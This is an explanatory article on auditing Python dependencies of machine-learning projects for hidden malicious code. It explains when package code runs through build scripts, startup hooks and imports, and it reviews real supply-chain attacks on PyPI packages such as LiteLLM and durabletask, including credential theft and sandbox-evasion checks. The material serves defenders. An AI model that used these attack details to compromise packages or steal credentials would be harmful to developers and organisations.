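# Auditing machine-learning dependencies for hidden, conditionally activated malicious code

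## How Python packages are installed and when their code runs

Dependency auditing means examining the third-party code a program relies on. Machine-learning projects rely on a lot of it. Most of them use Python, and the command that installs a framework such as PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, also installs dozens of smaller packages by developers the user has never heard of. One of those developers, or someone who has stolen a developer's password, can put harmful code into the next release. If the code stays inactive until it reaches a particular kind of machine, ordinary tests will pass. To look for it, an auditor first has to know how Python packages are installed and when their code can run.

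### Packages and their dependencies

A package is a named, versioned bundle of code that an installer downloads from an index, an online repository of packages. The standard installer, pip, uses PyPI (the Python Package Index) by default. Any developer can upload to PyPI, which hosts about 700,000 packages according to *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025). Programmers also use "package" for the folder of code that a program loads with an `import` statement, and this folder's name can differ from the name used to install it. In the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, for example, a user installs a project called foo and then imports bar. A program's import lines therefore don't reliably show which packages came from PyPI.

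Developers publish a release as a source distribution, a wheel, or both. A source distribution contains source code and build instructions, and the user's machine has to build it before installing it. A wheel is an already built package, stored as a zip archive with a different file extension, so the installer only has to put its contents in the right place. Many wheels contain native extensions, which are machine code usually compiled from C or C++. Native extensions make numerical work fast, but reviewers cannot read them as Python source. *Pyronia* (2019) examined a sample of Python programs for small connected devices and found C or C++ components in 82% of the 50 most used libraries. Numerical libraries rely on compiled code at least as heavily.

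Installing one Python package can also install others that it depends on. Leaf-sorter, an invented project, trains a network to recognise plant species in photographs. Its author asked for one package, a training framework called mossnet. Mossnet needs pictray to read image files, and pictray needs tickbar, which draws a progress bar and is two hundred lines long.

```
leaf-sorter              the project
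└── mossnet==2.4.1       direct dependency
    └── pictray>=1.2     transitive dependency
        └── tickbar      transitive dependency, any version
```

Mossnet is a direct dependency of leaf-sorter because leaf-sorter's author chose it. Pictray and tickbar are transitive dependencies, which are included because another dependency needs them. Together, these dependencies form the project's dependency tree, and leaf-sorter's author may never have seen the packages at its lowest levels.

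### How an installer picks versions

pip follows a simple rule: of all the versions that satisfy the stated requirements, it installs the latest. The newer installer uv also generally prefers the latest version, according to Astral's *Resolver internals*. For leaf-sorter, pip starts with mossnet 2.4.1, because the project pins that exact version. It reads mossnet's requirements, takes the newest pictray from 1.2 upwards, reads pictray's requirements in turn, and takes the newest tickbar there is.

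When two choices are incompatible, pip backtracks by discarding a choice and trying an older release. In an example from pip's *Dependency Resolution*, pip downloads eleven releases of an imaginary package, cup, while looking for one compatible with another package, spoon.

Suppose that on Monday the newest tickbar is 0.9.3. On Tuesday somebody with publishing rights, the power to release a new version, uploads 0.9.4. On Wednesday a colleague sets up a new machine for leaf-sorter and gets 0.9.4. No line of the project has changed and nobody on the team has decided anything. The author did pin mossnet, but that pin has no effect on what mossnet's own dependencies bring in. Monday's machine meanwhile keeps 0.9.3, since pip prefers to leave an installed version alone unless the user passes the `--upgrade` option. Two machines built from the same instructions now run different code, and a careful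 audit of one tells us little about the other. (A lockfile, which fixes the exact version and cryptographic hash of every package, prevents this.)

Open-ended requirements like these are consistent with pip's own guidance, which generally discourages upper limits on versions because they make conflicts harder to resolve. Without those limits, new releases reach downstream users by default. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2023) lists automatic resolution among the weaknesses of package registries because it can silently install a malicious version. pip skips pre-releases by default, but this offers little protection when the attacker chooses the version number.

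Using a second package index can also expose a company to an attack called dependency confusion. If the company keeps private packages on its own server and adds that server with pip's `--extra-index-url` option, pip gives neither index priority and takes the best version number from either. An attacker can then publish a package on PyPI under a private package's name with a higher version number, and pip may install it instead.

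### Four moments at which package code can run

A package's code can run at four points: during installation, when the Python interpreter starts, when a program imports the package, and when the program later calls one of the package's functions.

pip installs a wheel by unpacking it, which runs none of the package's code. Building a source distribution does run package code, because pip runs either `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program inside the archive, or a build tool named in the package's configuration file. pip gives that tool its own environment, but the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that this environment is not a sandbox, and build code can read the user's files like any other program.

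According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, the installer has to build a source distribution to learn the distribution's dependencies. Code may therefore run while pip is still deciding what to install, and even under the `--dry-run` option, which installs nothing. Because pip can backtrack, it could run code from a release, then reject the release and leave no entry for it in the list of installed packages.

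Attackers have often used installation to run malicious code. Ryan and colleagues labelled the harmful statements in 370 malicious packages, drawn at random from a registry of known cases, and found 86% of those statements in `setup.py`. I wouldn't assume that share holds for all malicious packages.

The registry contains only malicious packages that someone detected, and `setup.py` is an obvious place to look. Installation is the easiest moment for a defender to monitor because it happens at a known time, the build code is in a known place, and a progress-bar package that opens a network connection during its build is clearly suspicious.

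Startup hooks, which Python looks for in its package folders each time it starts, are a less familiar way for packages to run code. One kind is a `.pth` file, which mainly lists extra folders to search, but Python executes any line in it that begins with `import`. Another is `sitecustomize.py`, which Python imports if it finds it. The Python documentation's *site* page states that executable `.pth` lines run at every start, whether or not the program uses the package concerned. A wheel can include a `.pth` file, so avoiding source distributions does not prevent this. Attackers used this method against machine-learning packages in 2026.

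An auditor can also trigger this kind of code by accident. Cisco Talos, a security research group, planted a harmless `sitecustomize.py` as a test. Running `pip freeze`, the usual command for listing installed packages, set it off because pip is itself a Python program.

Python 3.15, announced on 9 October (van Kemenade, 2026, *Python 3.15.0 (final) is here!*), deprecates the `import` lines in `.pth` files but still runs them in most cases; Python 3.18 will ignore them. They are replaced by `.start` files, which name functions for Python to call at startup. In *PEP 829*, which proposed the change, Warsaw (2026) argues that a plain file listing will then show where startup code is. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes the old route as closing, which is true only of the `.pth` lines. Python's Steering Council, which rules on changes to the language, accepted *PEP 829* but asked for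 an explicit acknowledgement that the broader threat is unchanged, because a malicious package can still run code at startup.

Even so, startup hooks are fairly easy to find. A defender can list a wheel's contents before installing it and check the package folders afterwards for files that build code wrote there. Starting Python with the `-S` option turns the hooks off. Few packages need startup hooks. A contributor to *Idea*, a discussion among Python developers about requiring consent for startup files, thought public packages should ship them "not often, potentially never".

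Most programmers think of a package's code as running when the package is imported. When leaf-sorter imports mossnet, Python runs the top-level statements in mossnet's files. If those statements import pictray, which imports tickbar, Python runs the top-level statements in both of those packages too. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) lists less obvious code that also runs at import, including class bodies, the default values of function arguments, and the initialisation routine of a native extension. All of this code can read files, open network connections and start other programs before leaf-sorter calls any function.

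A defender can read a package's Python code but not its native code. A single import statement triggers any code that runs on import, so the defender doesn't need to know what the package is for. Python 3.15 adds lazy imports, which complicate this test a little. *PEP 810* specifies that a lazy import postpones loading a module until the program first uses the imported name, so a test that only executes the import line may run none of the module's code.

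The last place to hide malicious code is in the bodies of ordinary functions, which run only when something calls them. Zhang and colleagues judge that this gives attackers the most places to hide code and the lowest chance that it will run, since users may never call the altered function. But an attacker can choose a function that every training run calls, perhaps millions of times, such as the routine that loads an image. Code hidden this way is also the hardest for a defender to detect, because there is no fixed file to inspect and a trial run reveals the behaviour only if it calls the right function with suitable arguments.

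### No isolation between packages

Leaf-sorter's three packages run in a single process, and the operating system gives permissions to the process as a whole. Tickbar only needs to write to the screen, but it can read any file and contact any server that mossnet can. Sandboxing the whole process limits its total permissions, but as *Threadbox* (2025) describes, each part still has every permission that any part needs. Threadbox and Pyronia are research systems that attach permissions to individual functions or libraries, and standard Python has no equivalent.

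A virtual environment does not protect the machine from malicious packages. It gives a project its own set of packages to avoid version conflicts, but Cisco Talos points out that it shares the machine's file system and network.

Packages can also interfere with one another's files, because two packages with different names may install into the same folder. The Talos researchers used this to replace a function in pandas, a popular data-analysis library, by installing an unrelated package. A script that called the function then ran their code along with the original. An auditor who checked only the official pandas release would have found nothing wrong. The harm a package can do therefore doesn't depend on its size or apparent importance, and tickbar deserves as much suspicion as mossnet.

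### What a training machine exposes

Malicious code running on a training machine can reach the training data, which may be confidential, and the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained network and often the most expensive thing the project produces. The machine usually also has keys to a cloud account, so that jobs can fetch data and save results. It often has a token for a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share models. If the token permits writing, a thief can replace a published model as well as copy private ones.

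The keys are the easiest of these to steal. A key is short enough to send in one web request, and the thief can then use it to copy the weights from cloud storage. Uploading a large set of weights directly takes long enough that somebody might notice. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* identifies two weak spots in Python projects: keys that package code can read, and code that runs at installation or startup.

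*DySec* (2025) describes one such theft, in which a malicious package, phpass, sent environment variables, including Amazon cloud access keys, to an attacker's server. *CHASE* (2026) reports that another package that stole Amazon credentials stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. Cisco Talos reports that public repositories remove malicious packages within hours. That may well be typical once somebody notices a package, but it doesn't apply to packages that nobody has noticed.

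### Accidents, malice and activation conditions

Most security flaws in packages are mistakes. Chen and Li give the example of datamodel-code-generator, a tool that writes Python code from a data description. It copied one value from the description without checking it, so an attacker who controlled the description could insert a command that ran when somebody imported the generated file. Old native code can also introduce flaws by accident. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) found 39 packages, together downloaded more than 47 million times a month, that bundled a compiled library with a known vulnerability their Python code could reach.

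Malicious code is added deliberately and only has to run to do harm, while an accidental vulnerability does harm only if an attacker finds a way to exploit it, usually by supplying some input. Installing the newest version normally fixes a known vulnerability, but it is also how malicious code tends to arrive. Tools such as pip-audit, which compare installed packages with a database of reported problems, are useful against vulnerabilities, but a clean result cannot rule out malicious code that nobody has yet reported.

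An activation condition is a check that malicious code runs on its surroundings before running its payload, the part that does the harm. If the check fails, the payload does not run, and someone who installs, imports and uses the package on that machine may see nothing unusual.

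## Recorded attacks on machine-learning packages

Real attacks give some idea of how often attackers use activation conditions and how they get malicious code onto a package index. The best-documented attacks on packages that machine-learning teams install are one from December 2022 and seven from 2026.

### Torchtriton and dependency confusion

Besides stable releases, PyTorch's developers publish nightly builds, which are automatic snapshots of code still in development. In 2022 they distributed these builds from their own package index, along with torchtriton, a package that the Linux builds depended on. They had not registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, so anyone could register it there.

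In late December, somebody uploaded a malicious package named `torchtriton` to PyPI. When people installed PyTorch's nightly build, pip searched both PyPI and PyTorch's own index and chose the copy on PyPI. PyTorch said this happened because PyPI takes precedence over other indexes, and Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* says the same. Under pip's documented rule, however, the malicious package would have been chosen because it had the higher version number. Under either explanation, this was a dependency confusion attack that didn't require a stolen password.

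The package contained a compiled program that collected the machine's name, the user's name and all environment variables. It also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries. DNS is the system that turns site names into network addresses, and many firewalls let its traffic through. The program skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could take keys and configuration files but not a large set of model weights.

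This program ran only when something imported triton, not when the package was installed. PyTorch did not import triton by default, so some people who installed the nightly build probably never ran the program. Nothing suggests that the attacker intended the import as an activation condition.

The malicious copy was available from 25 to 30 December, when PyTorch learned of it. Wiz counted more than 3,000 downloads, compared with about 1.5 million for PyTorch's main package in the same period. The victims were installing PyTorch, and many had probably never heard of its dependency torchtriton. The uploader later claimed that they had no malicious intent and had deleted the data, but nobody has verified this. PyTorch renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

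### From a security scanner to LiteLLM and telnyx

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name that resembles a popular one. PyPI's *Incident Report* describes a different method, in which attackers add malware to packages that people already use. The malware steals publishing tokens from developers who install it, and the attackers use those tokens to release more malware.

One such chain began on 19 March 2026 in Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy in continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that test and build a project after each change. These jobs often have access to the project's secrets. According to BeyondMachines, a site that publishes security advisories, a group called TeamPCP put malicious code into Trivy and stole credentials from the CI jobs that ran it. The group then spread malware to more than 46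 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, and to tools from the security company Checkmarx.

On 24 March the attackers reached LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, which the project ran in CI as a security check. The attackers uploaded two releases directly to PyPI, apparently through one maintainer's account, without altering LiteLLM's repository or build system.

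LiteLLM version 1.82.7 had malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, part of its gateway server, and the code ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8, released 13 minutes later, added a `.pth` hook that runs whenever the Python interpreter starts. PyPI's report describes the malware as running on install. This is nearly accurate for 1.82.8, because almost any later step in a Python build starts the interpreter again. A machine that installed 1.82.7 but never loaded the gateway may not have run the malware.

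The startup hook also led to the attack's discovery. The security company Integrity360 reports that the hook set off a fork bomb, in which processes keep starting copies of themselves until the machine fails. This crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then found and reported the malware. The attackers tried to slow the response by flooding the GitHub discussion with automated comments and closing it as "not planned".

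LiteLLM says the malicious releases were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, when it blocked installation. PyPI's figure is more credible because FutureSearch only discovered the malware 69 minutes after the first upload. Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine. Based on the usual rate, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs did not specify a fixed version and so took the latest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, used fixed versions and was unaffected. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious releases might also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of CI pipelines.

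Three days after the LiteLLM attack, somebody published two malicious versions of telnyx, a client for a telephone and messaging service. Telnyx isn't a machine-learning package, but its compromise belongs to the same chain of attacks. According to BeyondMachines, the security firm Endor Labs assessed that the LiteLLM malware had most likely stolen telnyx's publishing token. If so, the attack spread from Trivy to LiteLLM and then to telnyx. isotope13's *Telnyx PyPI WAV Steganography Credential Stealer* reports that the malicious code ran at import and fetched the rest of the malware, which was hidden inside an audio file.

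The attacker's first telnyx release, 4.87.1, was broken, and the attacker replaced it with a working one 16 minutes later. The reported times again differ: Telnyx (2026) reports that the first version was uploaded at 03:51 UTC and quarantined at 10:13, over six hours later, while PyPI gives 3 hours and 42 minutes. The longer window is safer for searching old build logs for telnyx.

### Xinference, Lightning and durabletask

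An attacker compromised Xinference, a framework for running language models on one's own machines, and published versions 2.6.0, 2.6.1 and 2.6.2 on 22 April. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3000* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the attacker first used a malicious pull request to make a CI job leak its secrets. NSFOCUS's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Poisoning Warning* attributes the releases to stolen publishing credentials, and BeyondMachines' *Xinference PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* names a compromised automated account, XprobeBot. The three reports are compatible, since CI jobs often hold the credentials of automated accounts.

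Xinference's maintainers withdrew the versions after users noticed unusual activity on their servers. The code contained a comment crediting TeamPCP, but Satou (2026) reported in *TeamPCP strikes again* that the group denied involvement and blamed a copycat. StepSecurity found the malicious code among a module's top-level statements in 2.6.0 and inside a legitimate helper function in 2.6.2. A reviewer who learned where to look from the earlier release could therefore have missed it in the later one.

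The next attack was on PyTorch Lightning, a widely used library that organises PyTorch training code. On 30 April attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of its package, lightning. *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the malware was in the package's `__init__.py` file, which Python runs whenever the package is imported. PyPI quarantined the whole project the same day. Lightning AI, the company behind the library, was still investigating how the attackers got in when it updated its advisory on 12 May, according to Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In pytorch-lightning* (2026). On 11 May researchers found another attack that ran on import, in version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the client for Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM could tell its users they were safe because its code calls Mistral's service directly and never imports the package.

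The attack on durabletask later in May is the clearest case of activation conditions in this group. Durabletask is a Microsoft library for running long sequences of jobs, and attackers published three malicious versions after stealing its PyPI token. In *Microsoft's durabletask package on PyPi Compromised. Mini Shai Hulud attacks again... again!*, Silva analyzed the malware. When a program imported durabletask, a short piece of code in the package checked that the machine ran Linux, downloaded a second program and started it in the background. The first malicious version had this code in one file and the third had it in five, which made it more likely that any use of the library would trigger it.

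The second program also stopped if the machine's language setting was Russian or if the machine had two or fewer processors. Silva explains the processor check as a way to avoid automated sandboxes, which often run on small virtual machines. A training server has far more than two processors and would pass. An auditor reading durabletask's own files would have found the Linux check and the download, but not the language and processor checks, because the second program was on the attacker's server.

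If the conditions held, the program stole passwords, cloud keys and settings for AI coding tools, and tried to copy itself to other machines in the same cloud account. A separate disk-wiping function ran only if the attacker's server sent an instruction, the machine had Israeli or Iranian settings, and a random draw with a one-in-six chance succeeded.

### The second LiteLLM attack

In March, attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release system by uploading files directly. LiteLLM then built a new system with isolated environments and stronger checks, but in October an attacker made it publish malware.

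*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a LiteLLM developer committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company soon removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. With the owner's access, the attacker ran CI jobs that leaked more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

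LiteLLM normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release system fetch code from a malicious repository, but couldn't get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and push the change through. On 21 October, the attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have allowed the attacker to remove the two-person rule anyway.

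*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two startup hooks that the release installed. One was a `.pth` file that launched a credential stealer whenever Python started. The other was a `sitecustomize.py` that started a background program, which downloaded and ran new code from the attacker every hour. Neither file was in LiteLLM's public repository or the source distribution. The only trace of the attack in the source distribution was one added line in a build configuration file, so an auditor reading the code had to open the wheel to find the malware.

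The release reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and the company had it frozen by 13:23. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could run. Criminals use stolen accounts to run models at the owner's expense. Martin does not name the October attacker. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

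Old credentials also contributed to earlier attacks. PyPI (2024) reviewed an attack on the machine-learning package Ultralytics and noted that projects can revoke unused publishing tokens if they publish releases another way.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, 33 minutes apart. Both used a `.pth` startup hook and collected credentials, mainly for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The hook set a marker that stopped the stealer from running again in the processes it started. This prevented the kind of runaway process creation that exposed LiteLLM 1.82.8. The second version used new file names, so a search for the first version's files would have missed it.

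Microsoft had not explained the attack by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that Microsoft's repository had no tag for version 1.26.1 and that the release consisted of only a wheel, although the project normally also publishes a source distribution and a matching core package. Someone probably built the release elsewhere and uploaded it directly. An auditor can check for mismatches like these without reading any code.

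Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says the releases were available for about 45 minutes, while Read confirms only that they were gone by 21:30 UTC, 55 minutes after the first upload. At the package's usual rate of 41,000 downloads a week, either duration would mean roughly 200 downloads. The attacker sent the stolen data to a free web service that accepts at most 100 requests per address, and Read found that it had captured no more than 50.

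### Comparing the eight attacks

| Package and date | Route of entry | Who held publishing rights | When the code ran | Activation condition | Time until removal | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, Dec 2022 | Same name on a second index | The attacker, on PyPI | Import of triton | None found | About 5 days | Over 3,000 |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, Mar 2026 | Credentials stolen through Trivy | Company; one maintainer's account was enough | Loading the gateway; Python startup in 1.82.8 | None reported | 2 h 32 min (PyPI) | Over 119,000 |
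| telnyx, Mar 2026 | Stolen credentials, probably through LiteLLM | Company | Import | None reported; different malware for Windows | 3 h 42 min (PyPI) or 6 h 22 min (Telnyx) | Not known |
| xinference, Apr 2026 | Secrets leaked from CI | Project team and an automated account | Import in 2.6.0; inside a helper function in 2.6.2 | None reported | Exact time not known | Not known |
| lightning, Apr 2026 | Not established | Company | Import | None reported | Same day | Not known |
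| durabletask, May 2026 | Stolen PyPI token | Microsoft | Import | Linux; then not Russian and more than two processors | Not known | Not known |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, Oct 2026 | Unrevoked key, then stolen GitHub tokens | Company release system with two approvals | Python startup | None reported | 1 h 43 min | About 49,000 |
| agent-framework, Nov 2026 | Not established | Microsoft | Python startup | None reported | 45 to 55 min | Roughly 200, estimated |

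None of these accounts describes malicious code in `setup.py`, where Ryan and colleagues found most of the harmful statements in their sample. Many packages in that sample were presumably new and had misleading names. The attackers in the table had taken over packages that users already imported, or the name of such a package, so they could wait for Python to load the code. Refusing source distributions would probably not have stopped any of the eight attacks.

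Reading the project's repository would not have helped much either. In the two LiteLLM attacks and the telnyx and agent-framework attacks, investigators found no malicious code in the public source, so an audit has to examine the files that pip installs.

A release's signature is weak evidence if the attacker controls the system that signs it. LiteLLM says its own pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

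Fast removal mattered more than any of these checks. Every malicious 2026 release whose removal time is known to the hour was taken down in under seven hours, and PyPI now advises users to wait a few days before installing new releases. Users who had pinned an exact version before the attack were also safe.

### Team-run projects and single credentials

All seven of the 2026 attacks hit projects run by a company or a team, and at least five depended on stolen credentials. The cause is unconfirmed for lightning and agent-framework. Most of these attacks don't involve the kind of target that discussions of dependency risk often focus on, an obscure package that one volunteer maintains. That description fits the xz backdoor of 2024, which an attacker added to a compression library after winning the trust of its overworked maintainer.

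Even when a project had a team, a single account or token could be enough to publish a release. One maintainer's account was apparently enough to publish LiteLLM in March, and one token was enough for durabletask. In October LiteLLM required two approvals, but the owner's GitHub token could override them. It is therefore more useful for an auditor to know which accounts or tokens can publish a release alone than how many contributors are listed on a project's page.

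These attacks don't show that packages with one maintainer are safer. The attackers wanted credentials from as many machines as possible, which made popular packages attractive, and these usually have teams. Popular packages also have more users who might notice something wrong, so a malicious release of tickbar, the small progress-bar package in leaf-sorter's dependency tree, could go unnoticed for much longer.

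### Attacks that nobody has found

Only one of the eight, durabletask, had conditions that look designed to avoid detection. Attackers may rarely use such conditions, or attacks with effective ones may be missing from the table because nobody has discovered them.

People discovered several of these attacks because the malware had noticeable effects. LiteLLM 1.82.8 crashed a computer, and Xinference's users saw strange activity on their servers. PyPI received 13 reports about the March LiteLLM releases, or about one for every 9,000 downloads. If the payload had run on only one machine in a thousand, the expected number of reports at the same rate would have been 0.013, so most likely nobody would have reported anything. The rate of independent discovery was probably lower than one per 9,000 downloads, since some of the 13 people may have read about the attack before reporting it.

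This estimate leaves out researchers who scan new releases without running them. An activation condition does not hide code from them, and the download code in durabletask was easy to read. But scanners also miss some malicious packages, such as the credential-stealing one described in *CHASE*, which stayed on PyPI for more than three years.

The attackers' aims may explain part of the pattern. A thief collecting cloud keys has a few hours before PyPI removes the release, and every condition on when the code runs reduces the number of victims. An attacker who wanted one laboratory's model would lose nothing by keeping the code inactive everywhere else.

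## Listing every package a PyTorch project installs

If malicious code stays inactive on most machines, there may be no public warning that names the package. An auditor then needs a complete list of the installed packages and has to examine each one. Package metadata supplies most of that list, but the auditor has to search for the rest.

### The dependencies of torch

PyTorch's PyPI package is named torch. PyTorch's page for the current stable release, *torch 2.15.0* (2026), lists 14 direct dependencies. Seven are general tools: filelock (file locks), fsspec (access to local and remote files), jinja2 (text templates), networkx (graphs), setuptools (building packages), sympy (symbolic algebra) and typing-extensions (type annotations). The other seven support Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general programs on its graphics chips.

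Without the GPU packages, the transitive dependencies add only one more level. Jinja2 depends on markupsafe and sympy depends on mpmath, bringing the total to ten packages, including torch.

```
torch 2.15.0
├── filelock
├── fsspec
├── jinja2
│   └── markupsafe
├── networkx
├── setuptools
├── sympy
│   └── mpmath
└── typing-extensions
```

A CUDA install is larger, mostly because of one line in the metadata. Torch requires Nvidia's cuda-toolkit with ten extras, which are optional groups of dependencies that a requirement turns on by naming them in square brackets. If each extra brings in one Nvidia library, and the package cuda-bindings brings in its helper cuda-pathfinder, the total comes to 28. That figure comes from metadata, and a real install may differ by a package or two. An auditor can get the exact list for a given machine from pip:

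```
python -m pip install --dry-run --ignore-installed \
    --only-binary :all: --report torch.json torch
```

This command writes the version, download address and hash of every package to a file without installing anything. The `--ignore-installed` option makes pip include packages that the machine already has. The `--only-binary` option makes pip reject source distributions, whose build code can run even during a dry run.

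Torch pins five of its seven GPU dependencies to an exact version, such as 13.2.2 for cuda-toolkit. None of the seven general tools it depends on has an upper version limit, and filelock and jinja2 have no limit at all. A new release of filelock therefore reaches the next person who installs torch, whereas a new release of cuda-toolkit reaches them only after a torch release that changes the pinned version.

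### The chain from torch to sympy to mpmath

Torch requires sympy 1.13.3 or later, so pip installs the newest stable version, 1.14.0, uploaded in April 2025. Sympy needs mpmath, a library for arithmetic with very many digits, and accepts versions from 1.1.0 up to but not including 1.4. The newest mpmath is 1.4.1, so a new torch install gets the older 1.3.0, released in March 2023. The chain ends there, since mpmath (2023) lists no dependencies for 1.3.0.

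Sympy's developers added the limit in 2024, after an alpha release of mpmath 1.4.0 broke sympy 1.12. In SymPy's *maint(deps)*, the proposed change that introduced the limit, one developer objected that nobody can know whether a future version will be compatible, and that a limit stops people from installing versions that would have worked. The maintainer preparing the release replied that the next mpmath was likely to cause problems, and that the limit could be relaxed later. When mpmath 1.4.0 came out, Benjamin (2026) wrote in *mpmath 1.4.0 released* that he didn't think it broke anything in sympy, though some operations would show deprecation warnings. Because of the limit, most users didn't see those warnings.

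The limit offers only partial protection against a malicious mpmath release. It has kept the 1.4 releases out of new torch installs since February 2026, and it would also have blocked a malicious 1.4.2. But an attacker with publishing rights to mpmath could number the malicious release 1.3.1, and pip would choose it because it satisfies sympy's requirement and is higher than 1.3.0.

Benjamin expected the next sympy release to raise the limit, and torch will accept that release as soon as it appears. A new torch install would then change both sympy and mpmath, with the mpmath change covering three years of development. An auditor can prepare for this because a release candidate of sympy 1.15.0 has been public since 17 November, according to pepy.tech's *sympy*.

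The same download counts show why it is useful to record the version on each machine. In the last quarter, 85% of sympy downloads were of 1.14.0, but 10% were of 1.13.1, which is too old for torch 2.15.0. Many machines are evidently still installing sympy for something other than torch 2.15.0, perhaps an older torch.

### Adding transformers, datasets and accelerate

Few projects install torch alone. Many add three libraries from Hugging Face: transformers, which loads and runs published models; datasets, which downloads and prepares training data; and accelerate, which spreads training over several GPUs. With the versions current in late 2025, these three added roughly 40 packages to those torch installs, more than half of them through datasets. These figures are approximate because the libraries' requirements change from release to release.

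| Installed packages | CPU | CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| torch 2.15.0 and its dependencies | 10 | about 28 |
| With transformers, datasets and accelerate | about 50 | about 70 |

Torch requires the plain fsspec package, which has no required dependencies. Datasets requires fsspec with its http extra, which adds aiohttp, a library for web requests, and the several other packages aiohttp needs. Datasets has also set an upper limit on fsspec's version, so adding datasets to a project can give torch an older fsspec than before. An auditor should therefore resolve the whole project in one run, because separate lists for torch and datasets, when combined, may differ from what pip installs.

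### Differences between machines

The same command can install different packages on different machines. A requirement can carry a condition, such as a particular operating system or Python version, and pip skips the requirement on machines that don't meet it. The builds of torch also differ, with a 539 MB wheel for ordinary Linux machines and a 127 MB wheel for Windows. The Linux wheels on PyPI are CUDA builds, according to PyTorch's *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)*. A Linux laptop with no GPU therefore gets the Nvidia packages too, unless its owner uses PyTorch's separate index for CPU builds. That index also has all ten packages in the CPU build's dependency tree, so pip doesn't have to search PyPI as well, which would risk dependency confusion.

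Older machines can end up with an older torch. Version 2.15.0 needs Python 3.11 and has no wheel for Macs with Intel processors, so pip looks for an earlier release that fits those machines. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) adds that 2.15 has no CUDA 12 wheels, which ends support for three older generations of Nvidia GPUs. A team that still uses those GPUs has to keep torch 2.14 or build its own copy. A team can catch these differences by running the pip report once on each kind of machine: the developers' laptops, the CI jobs and the training servers. A wheel's metadata also lists the conditions for installing a dependency, after a semicolon, and PyTorch's index offers that metadata as a separate small file.

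Extras are easy to overlook because somebody has to request them. Mpmath, for example, has an extra that adds gmpy2, a faster compiled library for arithmetic. Red Hat Bugzilla's *F44FailsToInstall* (2026) shows that in January this extra's requirement in mpmath's configuration named an alpha release of gmpy2. Pip normally skips pre-releases but accepts one when a requirement names it, so requesting an extra can install unfinished code. A wheel's metadata lists the available extras. An installed environment doesn't record which ones somebody requested, but pip's report does, and searching the project's requirement files for square brackets will find most of them.

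Other packages are on a machine because a person or a hosting company installed them, and a project's own requirement files would not list them. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, some of the shared Python installations include torch 2.4.0 or 2.7.0, and users can make virtual environments that load torch from them. Databricks, a company that rents out ready-made environments, added lightning, ultralytics and a set of CUDA 13 libraries in version 6 of its AI environment. Attackers have compromised other versions of lightning and ultralytics.

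To find such packages, an auditor compares the resolved list with what is on the machine's disk. Every package that pip installs leaves a folder ending in `.dist-info`, which holds the package's name, version and a list of its files. Packages missing from the resolved list came from somewhere else, as did most files that no package lists, apart from caches that Python creates. Reading these folders with ordinary file tools is safer than using pip, because starting pip also runs any startup hooks. On a machine the auditor already trusts, they can run `pip check` to find version conflicts caused by manual changes. When one sympy user manually upgraded mpmath to 1.4.0, pip allowed it, and only `pip check` reported that sympy required an earlier version.

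### Code that no dependency list names

Before pip builds a source distribution, it installs the required build tools in a temporary environment, which it later deletes. For example, piwheels (2025), a service that builds wheels for Raspberry Pi computers, logged pip downloading setuptools to build one of Nvidia's CUDA packages. An auditor can find the build tools in the `build-system` section of a package's `pyproject.toml` file or in pip's verbose log.

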